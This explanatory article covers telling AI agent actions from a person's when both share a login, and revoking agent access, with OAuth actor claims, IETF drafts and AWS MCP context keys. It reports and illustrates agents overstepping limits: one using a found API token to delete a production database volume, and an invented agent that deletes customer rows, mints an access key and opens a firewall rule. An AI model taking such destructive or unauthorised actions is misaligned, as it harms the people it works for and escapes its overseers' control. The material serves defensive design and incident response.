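# Telling an AI agent's actions from a person's when both use the same login, and cutting the agent off quickly

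## Why a log cannot tell an agent from the person whose login it uses

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no step-by-step human approval. Coding agents edit files and run commands, browser agents fill in forms on websites, and office agents read mail and update records. Most of the systems they use require a login, and many agents use the login of the person they work for, so the services record that person as the one who acted. If something goes wrong, an investigator has to work out which actions were the agent's, and someone has to cut off the agent's access, usually before the investigator has an answer.

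### Credentials, tokens and the party behind a request

A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or session cookie. People usually enter a password once, to log in. This opens a session, a period of continued access during which the browser or program presents another credential instead of the password. Websites mostly use cookies for this, and programs mostly use access tokens, which are usually short-lived. An authorization server issues the access token, and the program, called the client, sends it with each request. The resource server, which holds the data or runs the machines, accepts the token and performs the requested action. Many clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to get new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token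 for another, allows for refresh tokens where a client must keep working when the user is no longer present.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which a client can use without proving that it is the rightful holder. A service that receives one can verify the token and identify the person it stands for, but it cannot tell from the token alone whether that person, a script or an agent sent it.

The subject is the person or system whose authority a request uses, and the actor is the party that makes the request. Jones and colleagues explain the difference with a server A that calls a backend service C for a user B. Under delegation, A uses its own credentials with a note that it acts for B, so C can record both. Under impersonation, A receives a credential that identifies only B, and A is then "indistinguishable" from B within the rights that the credential grants. Some parts of the identity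 system may have information about the impersonation, but the standard does not require this. An administrator can restrict an impersonating party to certain actions, a short period or a single use. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do with a person's identity, but they do not help the log show which of them made a request.

In the arrangement the standard describes, an authorization server deliberately issues a token for the purpose. An agent that uses a person's existing key achieves the same effect without anyone arranging it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) calls giving an agent a human's credentials a workaround that destroys attribution, because every downstream log shows the agent's action exactly as it would show the person's own. Oswal and Cadeddu build a control system for agents and offer a design argument without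 measurements from deployments, but this point needs no measurements because it follows from what a bearer token contains.

### How agents come to hold people's credentials

A developer's machine often holds cloud keys in configuration files and in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the developer's shell variables at startup, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*. A developer who stores Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys in Claude Code's settings, so that the agent can reach models through Amazon's Bedrock service, may also be giving those keys to every shell command and subprocess the agent starts and to every MCP server, according to *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?* by the security company Imperva. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context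 Protocol. If the keys have broad permissions, they give access to the whole AWS account.

Imperva sells protection against this kind of risk, but Anthropic's own description of Claude Code's defaults supports the same conclusion. Anthropic states that the sandbox around Claude Code's shell commands, which the operating system enforces, is off until the user turns it on. Even then, local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. To protect credentials, the user must also list, in a further setting, the files and variables that sandboxed commands are not allowed to read.

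An agent can also find a credential that nobody meant it to have. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, a customer of the hosting company Railway, found an API token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, the storage behind a live database. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway's API carried out the request as it would have for a command-line tool or an automated deployment. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains and had not known that it could delete anything else. The incident took nine seconds, and Railway later recovered the data.

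With browser agents, the person often does the logging in. When a task on ChatGPT agent requires a login, the agent pauses while the user takes over its virtual browser, signs in and hands back control. The user passes the password check and any second factor in person, and the agent continues in the logged-in session. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* adds that cookies persist from one session to the next. Notebookcheck's account of ChatGPT's cloud browser points out that a stolen or borrowed session cookie is enough to enter an account without a password or second factor. That browser runs on a remote computer, keeps its cookies separate from the user's, and continues working after the user shuts the laptop. Because the cookies are separate, a website that records sessions has two to compare. Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since retired, let an agent work on sites where the user was already logged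 in. It also had a logged-out mode in which the agent used no existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

A connector is a tidier way to give an agent access to a service such as a mailbox or a hosting account. The user approves access on a consent screen, the service issues tokens, and the connector stores them. Railway's MCP server works roughly this way. The user signs in through the browser and picks the workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the tokens are short-lived and are not stored on the user's disk. This narrows the agent's access, but whether the log names the connector or only the user depends on what the service records. A connector with a refresh token can also act while the user is asleep, so a 3 a.m. entry under an employee's name is not by itself evidence of an intruder.

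In the crudest arrangement, several programs share one API key. The log then records the name of the key's account, so an investigator cannot tell the agents apart from one another or from the scripts and people that also use the key.

### The incident

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. Dana, an engineer, has a coding agent that uses her cloud login from 14:00. At 14:05 the agent deletes 40,000 customer rows. At 14:06 it creates a new access key, and at 14:08 it opens a firewall rule. Dana, who is working at the same time, deploys a legitimate fix at 14:07. The alarm comes at 14:10, and at 14:12 the security team orders revocation, which means making a credential or session invalid before it expires. A simplified audit log of the four actions would look like this:

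| Time | User | Action | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | dana | Delete rows | Customer table, 40,000 rows | Success |
| 14:06 | dana | Create access key | Account "dana" | Success |
| 14:07 | dana | Deploy release | Production application | Success |
| 14:08 | dana | Open firewall rule | Production network | Success |

Every line is accurate. Dana's credential authorised all four actions, and the "User" column correctly names the subject, but the log has no column for the actor. Real logs have more fields, such as network addresses and program names, and some of these help. But an agent on Dana's laptop shares her address and may well run the same command-line tools she does.

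The exposure window is the time from an agent's first harmful action until none of its credentials work. This one opened at 14:05 and is still open at 14:12, because an order to revoke takes time to carry out and the key from 14:06 is a second credential that may keep working after Dana's login stops.

### What the missing actor costs an investigator

Dana can vouch for the deployment at 14:07, but she may never have seen the other three actions. The instructions and tool calls that led to those actions are kept, if anywhere, in the agent's session records, which may be on her machine or with the company that runs the model. Dana's log identifies one of the four potentially distinct parties listed in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026): the user who requested the task, the actor that chose the action, the runtime that holds the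 credential and the service that received the request.

Attribution is harder for an outside service, which can see the harmful actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but not the model vendor, the session or the customer account behind the agent. The vendor keeps logs that would identify the session and customer account, but it has no efficient way to find the right session from an outsider's report. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) illustrates this with an autonomous attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity inside the evaluation that had produced it. The attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected.

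Somebody then has to decide what to revoke. Disabling Dana's account stops the agent from using her login, but it also locks her out when she has just changed production and may need to change it again. Ending only the session that began at 14:00 keeps her account active, but the new key may still work. Nothing in the log makes that key look particularly suspicious, since engineers create keys for ordinary purposes and this one appeared a minute before an ordinary deployment.

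Undoing the agent's changes is hard for the same reason. If the team undoes everything done under Dana's name from 14:05 onwards, it also removes her fix, and the fault she repaired comes back. If the team undoes only what looks harmful, it will restore the customer rows but may well leave the firewall rule in place, because a network change one minute after a release could easily be part of the release.

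A person who deletes data, by mistake or on purpose, can also blame the agent, and a log that records only the shared login cannot disprove the claim. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agent systems, requires each entry in an agent's trace to carry its own attribution data because "an agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user".

Amazon has in effect disputed that it matters whether an agent or a person acted. After a December 2025 outage that press reports linked to its coding agent Kiro, the company called the cause "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Decoder reports the exchange in *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Amazon's explanation is a fair account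 of how a destructive change gets through, since an overly broad permission is a risk no matter who uses it. *Who Owns This Agent?* likewise concedes that human attackers create the same attribution gap, and scripts have run under engineers' names for decades.

An agent's actions are harder to reconstruct afterwards than a script's. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that anyone can list the calls a conventional service makes by reading its code, whereas a model chooses an agent's actions and their parameters while the agent runs. An investigator who learns that a deployment script ran under Dana's name can read the script. If an agent ran instead, the investigator has only whatever record somebody kept of that run.

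### How common the problem is

The most direct figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit that surveys security professionals. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not "very clearly" distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of people, while 32% could. The alliance's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), left out the word "very", which matters because the 68% presumably includes organisations that can tell the two apart some of the time. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. The two results are compatible if tracing is possible but takes work, but that would be little help when an agent must be cut off quickly.

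Baron also asked how organisations represent an agent's identity when it acts, and respondents could give several answers:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

So nearly a third have Dana's arrangement somewhere, and shared accounts, which hide the actor at least as well, are even more common. To limit an agent's access, 49% disable the identity it uses, 49% revoke active session tokens and 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in, while 7% have no clear mechanism. If the agent uses a person's login, disabling that identity locks the person out too. Only 29% were very confident that they could revoke a misbehaving agent's access rapidly. Organisations also disagree about who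 is responsible for an agent's unintended actions, with 28% naming security or IT teams, 25% development or engineering, and only 6% the user who started the agent.

The survey ran online in January 2026 and drew 228 responses from IT and security professionals in organisations of various sizes and locations. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysts handled the data and its interpretation. Aembit profits if buyers believe the gap is large. The alliance does not explain in its methodology note how it recruited respondents, and even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The figures support the claim that the problem is widespread, but not much more precise claims. In a second alliance survey, 18% of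 respondents were highly confident that their current systems could manage agent identities. That result also suggests a widespread problem, but the alliance again worked with an identity company, Strata.

### What six cybersecurity agencies asked for

On 1 May 2026 the United States' civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA, 2026), the National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents. The document, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, treats identity as no less important than privilege. It advises developers to construct each agent as "a distinct principal", a party in its own right, with its own unique keys or certificates. The agent should authenticate every call to a service through mutual transport layer security, a protocol in which both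 sides prove their identity with certificates. An access token that names the agent can also show the service who is calling. The guidance also calls for a trusted registry of all agents, and systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from it. If the agent had its own identity, Dana's log would contain two names, and the security team could disable only the agent's.

The agencies also say that agents should not modify their own privileges or start unapproved delegation without an expiry time and "recorded grant chains", which show who passed which rights to whom. Under these rules, an access key like the one from 14:06 would be forbidden, or would at least have a record of who granted it.

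Such records are of little use if the agent can edit them, so the guidance recommends isolating agents in environments without write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

The agencies ask for versioning and rollback (a return to an earlier state) that bring a system back to "known-good agent behaviours". Read literally, this would restore the agent's good behaviour but not the 40,000 deleted rows. Other passages come closer to covering data recovery by calling for reversibility after a task has run and for human approval before an agent deletes critical records. The guidance gives no procedure for restoration.

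All of this is advice. The agencies also recommend, more strictly, that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would have kept Dana's agent away from production altogether. A separate identity does not remove the danger seen in the Railway case, because an agent with its own identity could still have found that token on the disk, and Railway's interface would still have accepted it. The guidance warns that attackers can steal keys and tokens that are static, shared across agents or poorly protected. For high-impact or privileged actions, it calls for just-in-time credentials, which are issued only when needed. An appendix recommends replacing static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

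## Giving the agent its own name inside the access token

Dana's log has no column for the actor because the credential behind each request identified only her. OAuth, the framework that lets people give programs limited access to their accounts without sharing a password, already has a way to add a second name to the credential. This method is called delegation, and Jones and colleagues describe it in their token exchange standard.

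### How the exchange works

Before the exchange starts, the agent needs an identity of its own. It authenticates to the authorization server, for instance with a private key, and receives a token whose subject is the agent. Dana logs in as usual and receives a token whose subject is Dana. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The client sends both tokens to the authorization server, Dana's in a field called `subject_token` and the agent's in one called `actor_token`. It also specifies which service it wants to reach and which permissions it wants there.
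2. The server authenticates the client and validates both tokens.
3. The server decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a `may_act` field that identifies a party entitled to act for her, and the server can compare that field with the agent's token. Without one, the server relies on its own policy.
4. The server issues a new token. It copies the subject from Dana's token and the actor from the agent's.
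5. The client presents the new token to the resource server.

In the standard's worked example the result is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named fields, called claims, that the issuer typically signs. The decoded token for Dana's agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "customers.read customers.write",
  "exp": 1794322800,
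  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent-7"
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, `aud` identifies the service it is for, and `scope` lists the permissions. The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 15:00. The token's subject is Dana, and `act` identifies the agent as the actor. The `act` claim holds only identity information, so the agent's authority has no separate expiry time and ends with the token.

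With such a token, the database can write a line for 14:05 that reads "subject dana, actor coding-agent-7, delete rows, customer table". If the other services do the same, the log of the incident gains the column it lacked:

| Time | Subject | Actor | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | dana | coding-agent-7 | Delete 40,000 customer rows |
| 14:06 | dana | coding-agent-7 | Create access key |
| 14:07 | dana | none | Deploy release |
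| 14:08 | dana | coding-agent-7 | Open firewall rule |

The security team can now undo three actions and keep Dana's fix. It can also tell the authorization server to stop issuing tokens to coding-agent-7 while Dana stays logged in.

The log identifies the agent only if the token contains both identities and the service records the actor. Jones and colleagues define what goes into the token and how a service should use it for access decisions, but they do not require services to log the actor. A service that checks the token and then logs only `sub` produces the same four lines as before. Even when the authorization server receives both tokens, its policy and configuration determine whether the new token contains both identities. If the client sends only Dana's token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation.

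The standard also lets the server accept exchanges from clients that do not authenticate, but warns that anyone holding a stolen token could then trade it for others. Broad requests are risky too, because a client that asks for several permissions at several services in one token is asking for every permission at every service. If Dana's agent requested one token with write permission for the database and the network, the token would allow writing to both.

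The exchange does not invalidate the tokens that went into it. If the agent can still read Dana's original token from her disk, it can use that token directly and appear in the log as Dana. Revoking her original token also does not automatically revoke the new one, which is part of the problem of stopping an agent and everything it has started.

The access key from 14:06 is a worse gap because it belongs to the account "dana" and has no `act` claim. If the agent had used that key to open the firewall at 14:08, the actor column would have read "none", as it does for Dana's own deployment. An entry that identifies the agent is therefore good evidence that someone used the agent's token, but "none" is only weak evidence that Dana acted. A service could close this gap by refusing to create keys for any request that has an actor, since the standard lets it consider the current actor when it decides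 on access.

### What the Actor Profile adds

The standard leaves much of the detail to whoever deploys it, so two companies can both follow it and still produce tokens that they cannot interpret for each other. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common form for the `act` claim across three kinds of token. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards.

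The draft requires `act` to contain both an `iss` and a `sub`, which together identify the actor. Two companies may each have an agent called coding-agent-7, and the `iss` inside `act` shows which naming system the name comes from. That `iss` may differ from the server that signed the token. In one of McGuinness's examples, a travel company's internal token service signs a token for a booking tool whose name comes from the company's main authorization server.

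The draft also recommends a label, `sub_profile`, for the actor's type. One value is "ai_agent", and an actor can have more than one, such as "service ai_agent". A company could use the label to search its logs for every action by an AI agent, or to forbid agents from deleting production data whatever their names are. The label is optional. If it is missing, a service that sets rules by type must treat the actor as unclassified and should apply its stricter policy for unknown types. The label is also accurate only if whoever registered the agent described it correctly, because a service cannot tell from the token whether an actor labelled only "service" contains a language model.

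Many deployments try to infer the actor from `client_id`, the identifier of the application that obtained the token. The draft forbids treating it as the actor's identity. McGuinness points out that one registered application may run many agents, that requests may pass through intermediaries, and that tokens may cross between organisations, so the registration does not show which agent acted. In Dana's case the reason is simpler, because her deployment tool also has a `client_id` that differs from her own name, just as the agent's does. An authorization server must therefore not add an `act` claim merely because the subject and the client differ. It needs other evidence that a separate party is acting for the subject, such as a validated token from the agent or a recorded consent.

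An `act` claim names the party to which the server gave the token, so if a thief copies a bearer token and uses it, the log will blame the agent. Dana could also have her own actions logged as her agent's by taking its token from her laptop. To prevent this, the draft works with existing methods that tie a token to a cryptographic key. The `cnf` claim identifies the key, and the party presenting the token must prove that it holds the matching private key. In delegation, that key should belong to the current actor. This makes the name in the log much more reliable, provided that Dana and other programs cannot reach the agent's private key. Keeping the key in an ordinary file on her laptop would add little protection.

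McGuinness does not address whether a given agent should be allowed to act for a given person. Each organisation decides that itself, and organisations that exchange tokens have to agree on it. The draft recommends that services check the combination of subject and actor before sensitive actions, but does not require the check on every request. It also covers only tokens that a service can read directly. Some authorization servers issue opaque tokens, which are strings with no readable contents. A service that receives one has to query that server to find out what the token means, and the draft treats this as an optional compatibility route.

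### Naming the agent on the consent screen

Token exchange begins after the client has Dana's token, and the standard does not specify how the client gets it or whether Dana agreed to this particular agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes settling this at the consent screen, where people already approve applications.

In this design, the agent gives its identifier to the client application, and the client tries the action. If the service refuses because the access token is missing, invalid or lacks the needed permissions, the client sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with the agent's identifier in a field called `requested_actor`. Dana logs in if necessary and sees a screen listing the application, the agent and the permissions. If she approves, the server issues a short-lived, single-use code tied to Dana, the application and the agent. The client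 returns the code with an `actor_token` that authenticates the agent. The server checks that this is the agent Dana approved and then issues an access token containing all three identities.

This gives an investigator evidence that Dana decided to let this agent act for her, which token exchange alone does not. A second agent on her machine cannot use the approval unless it can also authenticate as the first. The evidence is limited, though. Under the detailed rules, the server only "MAY" display the consent screen, and the screen only "SHOULD" identify the agent, so a server could follow the rules and issue a token containing both names without Dana having seen the agent's. The proposal also doesn't specify how the agent gets its own token, although the design depends on the server being able to authenticate the agent.

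Consent at this level would not have prevented the deletion of the customer rows. The screen lists permissions such as reading email or writing to a calendar. Dana would presumably have approved write access to the customer table at 14:00 because the agent needed it for its work, and that approval would have covered the deletion at 14:05. The log would have recorded who deleted the rows and under whose approval.

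### When an agent passes work to another agent

Suppose that Dana's coding agent had handed the firewall change to a sub-agent that manages networks. The sub-agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, and the authorization server places the earlier actor inside the current one:

```json
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "production-network",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "iss": "example-login",
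    "sub": "network-agent-2",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "iss": "example-login",
      "sub": "coding-agent-7",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the party making the current request, and the innermost identifies the first party that acted for Dana. An investigator would learn from this token that network-agent-2 opened the firewall rule and that coding-agent-7 had passed it the work.

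Jones and colleagues treat the nested actors as "informational only", and a service must not base access decisions on them. The reason, according to the Actor Profile, is that an authorization server issuing a new token may copy the inner entry from the old one without checking it separately. The server's signature shows that the server included coding-agent-7 in the chain, but not that coding-agent-7 took part.

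McGuinness sets rules to keep the history intact. A server must copy all earlier entries unchanged, and if the chain exceeds the server's length limit, it must refuse the request instead of shortening the chain. The draft suggests that systems working across organisations should support at least four actors. If servers are honest and follow these rules, the history is useful, and that is probably enough inside one company, where everyone already relies on the same authorization server. But an attacker who controls a server can ignore the rules, so if a chain has passed through three companies, the last server can invent all the earlier entries.

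Two companion drafts add signatures to the chain. In one, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), each authorization server that adds an actor also signs a receipt for that step. The receipt records the server, the subject, the actor and the time. It also includes a hash of the previous receipt, which is a short value that would change if anyone altered that receipt. The receipts travel inside the token, and the service checks each one against the published keys of the server that made it. This prevents a later server from inventing steps and attributing them to earlier servers. Receipts do not help if the server that issued the current token is compromised. McGuinness also acknowledges that they add little within a single organisation, where the same server would sign the token and all the receipts. Dana's company would therefore gain little from them, and its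 tokens would be longer.

The other companion, *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses an authorization server that fabricates an agent's participation. Before the server issues a token, the agent signs a statement that identifies the agent, the subject and the service it wants the token for. The server checks the statement and includes it in the token, which must not go beyond the statement at that step. A dishonest server without the agent's private key cannot forge the statement, but it can leave it out, so the protection works only if the receiving service refuses tokens without one. The service also needs a trusted way to find the key of every agent it deals with, and there are usually more agents than authorization servers.

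The agent signs a proof to get access to a service, not for each action it takes there. A valid proof from coding-agent-7 would therefore show that it sought access to the customer database, but would not record a deletion. Linking the proof to the deletion still requires the database's log.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also has agents sign each step but keeps the evidence in a different place. With its "declared" chains, everyone relies on the authorization server to report the chain accurately, while "verified" chains add the agents' signatures. In the verified form, the authorization server keeps the signed statements, and the token carries a compact cryptographic commitment to them. This makes tokens smaller than if they carried every proof, but an investigator can check the agents' signatures months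 later only if the server has kept them. In both forms, an organisation can show the receiving service the whole chain, a selected part or only the current actor. A bank may not want an outside supplier to see the names of all its internal agents, but hiding them makes the supplier's log less useful in an investigation. Each chain also keeps the same identifier from start to finish, which helps investigators reconstruct a long chain from separate logs.

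### Where the proposals stand

Token exchange and the basic `act` claim are on the IETF's standards track. The proposals built on them are drafts by individuals, and an Internet-Draft lapses after six months at most unless its authors renew it:

| Proposal | Authors | Version date | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on the consent screen | Senarath and Dissanayaka | 25 August 2025 | Expired and archived in February 2026 |
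| Actor Profile | McGuinness | 30 April 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains | Prasad and colleagues | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Actor receipts | McGuinness | July 2026 | 5 January 2027 |
| Actor-signed proofs | McGuinness | 4 July 2026 | 5 January 2027 |

The Actor Profile has passed its expiry date, so it has lapsed unless McGuinness has posted a later version. Companies can still build on an expired draft, but two products might implement different drafts.

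At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, which he had used Claude to find and sort (*Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and Fletcher asked whether the group should try to combine them or whether it was too early. He also argued that representing agents requires more than `sub` and `act.sub`. Bjorn Hjelm complained that there were many solutions but no agreement on the problem. The group's chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, gave existing group documents priority over all the new ones and wanted to see people willing to implement and deploy a proposal before the group spent time on it.

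Three days later the IETF's leadership approved a new charter for the group, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026). The draft charter the IETF (2026) had sent out for comment included work on authorising automated agents that act for users, including across organisations. Its dated milestones, which ran to December 2026, were all for other documents. The IETF's list of slides for the group's July meeting included an analysis of use cases and gaps in agent authorisation, but no presentation had the Actor Profile in its title. Companies that want the agent's name in their tokens today can use the 2020 standard with their own conventions, but these may not work with another company's systems.

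### A separate account for the agent

An organisation can avoid most of this by giving the agent its own account, with its own permissions. The log's user column then contains the agent's name. Because the agent acts on its own behalf, this is neither delegation nor impersonation as the token exchange standard uses those terms. Kasselman (2026) likewise distinguishes between a user delegating authorisation to an agent and an agent obtaining its own.

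Amazon's general guidance for AWS recommends that programs of any kind use roles, which are identities with permissions but no permanent password or key. A program that assumes a role receives temporary credentials, and the audit log records the role. Dana's agent could have a role that allowed it to read the customer table and change a test environment but not create access keys. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, offers identities specifically for agents. An administrator can disable an agent's identity without affecting the accounts of the people the agent works for. For systems that accept only user accounts, Entra can also pair the agent's identity with its own user account.

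A separate account has practical advantages over an `act` claim. Older services that don't support `act` can still log an account name. The agent's permissions can be much narrower than Dana's, and disabling its account does not lock her out. For a job that runs every night on behalf of the whole company, there may be no particular person to put in the `sub` claim.

If Dana is one of twenty engineers who use the same agent account, the log entry for the deletion identifies the agent but not Dana, who gave it the task. Giving each engineer's agent its own account solves this, but creates many more accounts to set up, review and remove. Some services can also attach the user's name to an agent's session, which is one of the marks that cloud services add to requests.

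Permissions are harder to enforce when the agent has its own account. With delegation, a service can check what Dana is allowed to do and refuse the agent anything more. An agent with its own account has the same permissions no matter who is asking. If the account can read salary records, an engineer who isn't allowed to see them could ask the agent to fetch them. The agent or the service must then check the requester's rights separately, and a log that contains only the agent's name won't show whether they did.

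Delegation therefore gives the better record of work that Dana starts and supervises, as long as the services she uses can read and log the actor. A separate account suits unattended work and services that cannot handle delegation. An agent can also use both, since it has to authenticate as itself to supply the `actor_token` in a token exchange.

### Whether names would be enough

Giving every agent its own identity may reduce a company's need for process records from laptops, recordings of agent sessions and analysis of behaviour, because the log would already show who did what. If production accepts only short-lived tokens tied to the agent's key, and the agent cannot reach anyone else's credentials, the name in the log is a more reliable guide to who acted than any inference from typing speed or network addresses. Companies that can build such an environment should do so before they spend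 money on detecting agents by their behaviour.

Much of the access described so far does not go through such an environment. A browser agent in a person's logged-in session presents that person's cookie, which has no `act` claim, and no token exchange takes place. The agent may have a valid identity with its own vendor, but the website never receives it. Many older systems have a similar problem because they accept only a username and password or a fixed API key. A company can put a gateway in front of such a system to record the agent, but the system's own log will still show the account that the gateway used.

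Even in a modern environment, naming the agent in its access token doesn't identify it when it uses a copied key, like the token in the PocketOS incident. If Dana's agent had used a key from her configuration files, it would still have appeared as Dana, even with a role, an `act` claim and a signed proof for every step. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the token, such as a process record showing that the agent's program read the key file at 14:04.

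Several copies of coding-agent-7 may run for Dana at the same time, and even a correct name in the log does not show which one acted unless each copy has its own identifier. Fletcher's review of the drafts touches on this problem by distinguishing the identifier of an agent's class from that of a particular instance. The name also does not show whether the agent deleted the rows because Dana asked it to, because it misread her request or because it had read a web page containing hostile instructions. Investigators would need the agent's session record to find out, and it may not have been kept.

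Dedicated identities for agents were still in the minority in the Cloud Security Alliance survey. An organisation that has them may also run agents on shared accounts or people's logins, so an investigator there cannot assume that a log entry without an agent's name came from a person.

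## Marks that services add to requests made by agents

A service that sits between an agent and its target can label the agent's requests, even when the access token does not name the agent. Dana's agent still uses Dana's login, but the service adds a note that the request came through it. The target can log the note or base a decision on it.

### How AWS marks a request

Amazon runs several MCP servers for its cloud customers. The most general one, the AWS MCP Server, became generally available on 6 May 2026, according to AWS (2026), and lets an agent call any AWS API through a single tool. Others cover one product each, such as EKS, a service for running software in containers. A call through one of these managed servers works as follows:

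1. The agent's client signs the request with Dana's AWS credentials and sends it to the managed server.
2. The server authenticates the request and adds two labels, which AWS calls context keys. The first, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, has the value true. The second, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, contains the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.
3. The server forwards the request to the target service under Dana's identity. AWS calls this a forward access session, in which one service uses the original caller's identity to call another.
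4. The target service checks Dana's permissions, including any rules about the two keys, and performs or refuses the action.

AWS adds the keys inside its own systems, so a caller cannot forge them. Neither key identifies the agent, so if Dana ran two different coding agents through the same server, their requests would have identical marks.

### What the audit log then records

CloudTrail is the AWS audit log. In a sample record that AWS published on its security blog, the identity fields contain the developer's role and session, as they would for any other call, and the MCP server's name appears in three more fields. A shortened record of one deletion by Dana's agent, assuming that the customer table is in Amazon's DynamoDB database, could look like this:

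```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/Engineer/dana",
    "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "eventSource": "dynamodb.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteItem",
  "sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "userAgent": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "eventCategory": "Data"
}
```

An investigator can filter on `invokedBy` to separate these calls from the ones Dana made in her terminal. This record contains the server's name in place of the network address, so it doesn't show which machine the request came from. To find that, the investigator needs the `CallTool` event, which the MCP server records when the agent uses one of its tools. According to AWS's logging documentation, this event includes the source address, an exact copy of the parameters the agent sent, and a session identifier that links calls from the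 same session.

If the agent signs in through OAuth, CloudTrail also records the user's authorisation and each time a token is issued or refreshed. Later API calls include an identifier for that sign-in, which distinguishes the agent's session from Dana's other sessions under her name.

CloudTrail classifies the calls that a managed server makes to other services as data events, which it records only if the company has turned on data event logging, a setting that is easy to miss. Without it, the target services would still receive the marks and apply any policy based on them, but the company's log would have no entry for the deletion at 14:05.

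### A policy that stops the agent and not the person

Because the keys arrive with the request, an administrator can give Dana and her agent different permissions under the same login. This policy lets Dana delete customer rows and denies the same actions to anything that comes through a managed MCP server:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "AllowRowDeletion",
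      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["dynamodb:DeleteItem", "dynamodb:BatchWriteItem"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/customers"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DenyRowDeletionViaMCP",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["dynamodb:DeleteItem", "dynamodb:BatchWriteItem"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
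      }
    }
  ]
}
```

When the agent tries to delete a row through the managed server, both statements match, and AWS blocks the request because a denial always overrides a permission. When Dana deletes a row from her terminal, the condition in the second statement fails and only the permission applies. The list includes the batch action because it can delete many rows in one call, though denying it also prevents the agent from adding rows in bulk.

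The choice of which actions to deny matters. An example policy in AWS's reference documentation blocks deleting storage buckets, stored objects and whole database tables, but it would not have stopped Dana's agent, which deleted rows within a table.

The form of the condition also matters. According to the reference documentation, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is false when a person calls a service directly, but according to the security blog, the key is absent. A rule that denies requests marked true works either way. A rule that permits deletion only if the value is false would lock Dana out if the key is absent. A sample rule in AWS's introduction to the keys has a similar problem. It is labelled as a ban on other MCP servers, but it denies any EKS request whose server name is "not equal" to that of the EKS server. In AWS policies a "not equals" test also succeeds when the key is missing, so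 the rule would also block engineers' direct calls. The later example on the same blog avoids this by also requiring `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to be true.

An organisation can also apply such a rule to all its accounts at once. If it doesn't want agents to use managed MCP servers, it can deny every action that arrives through one.

### Where the mark is missing

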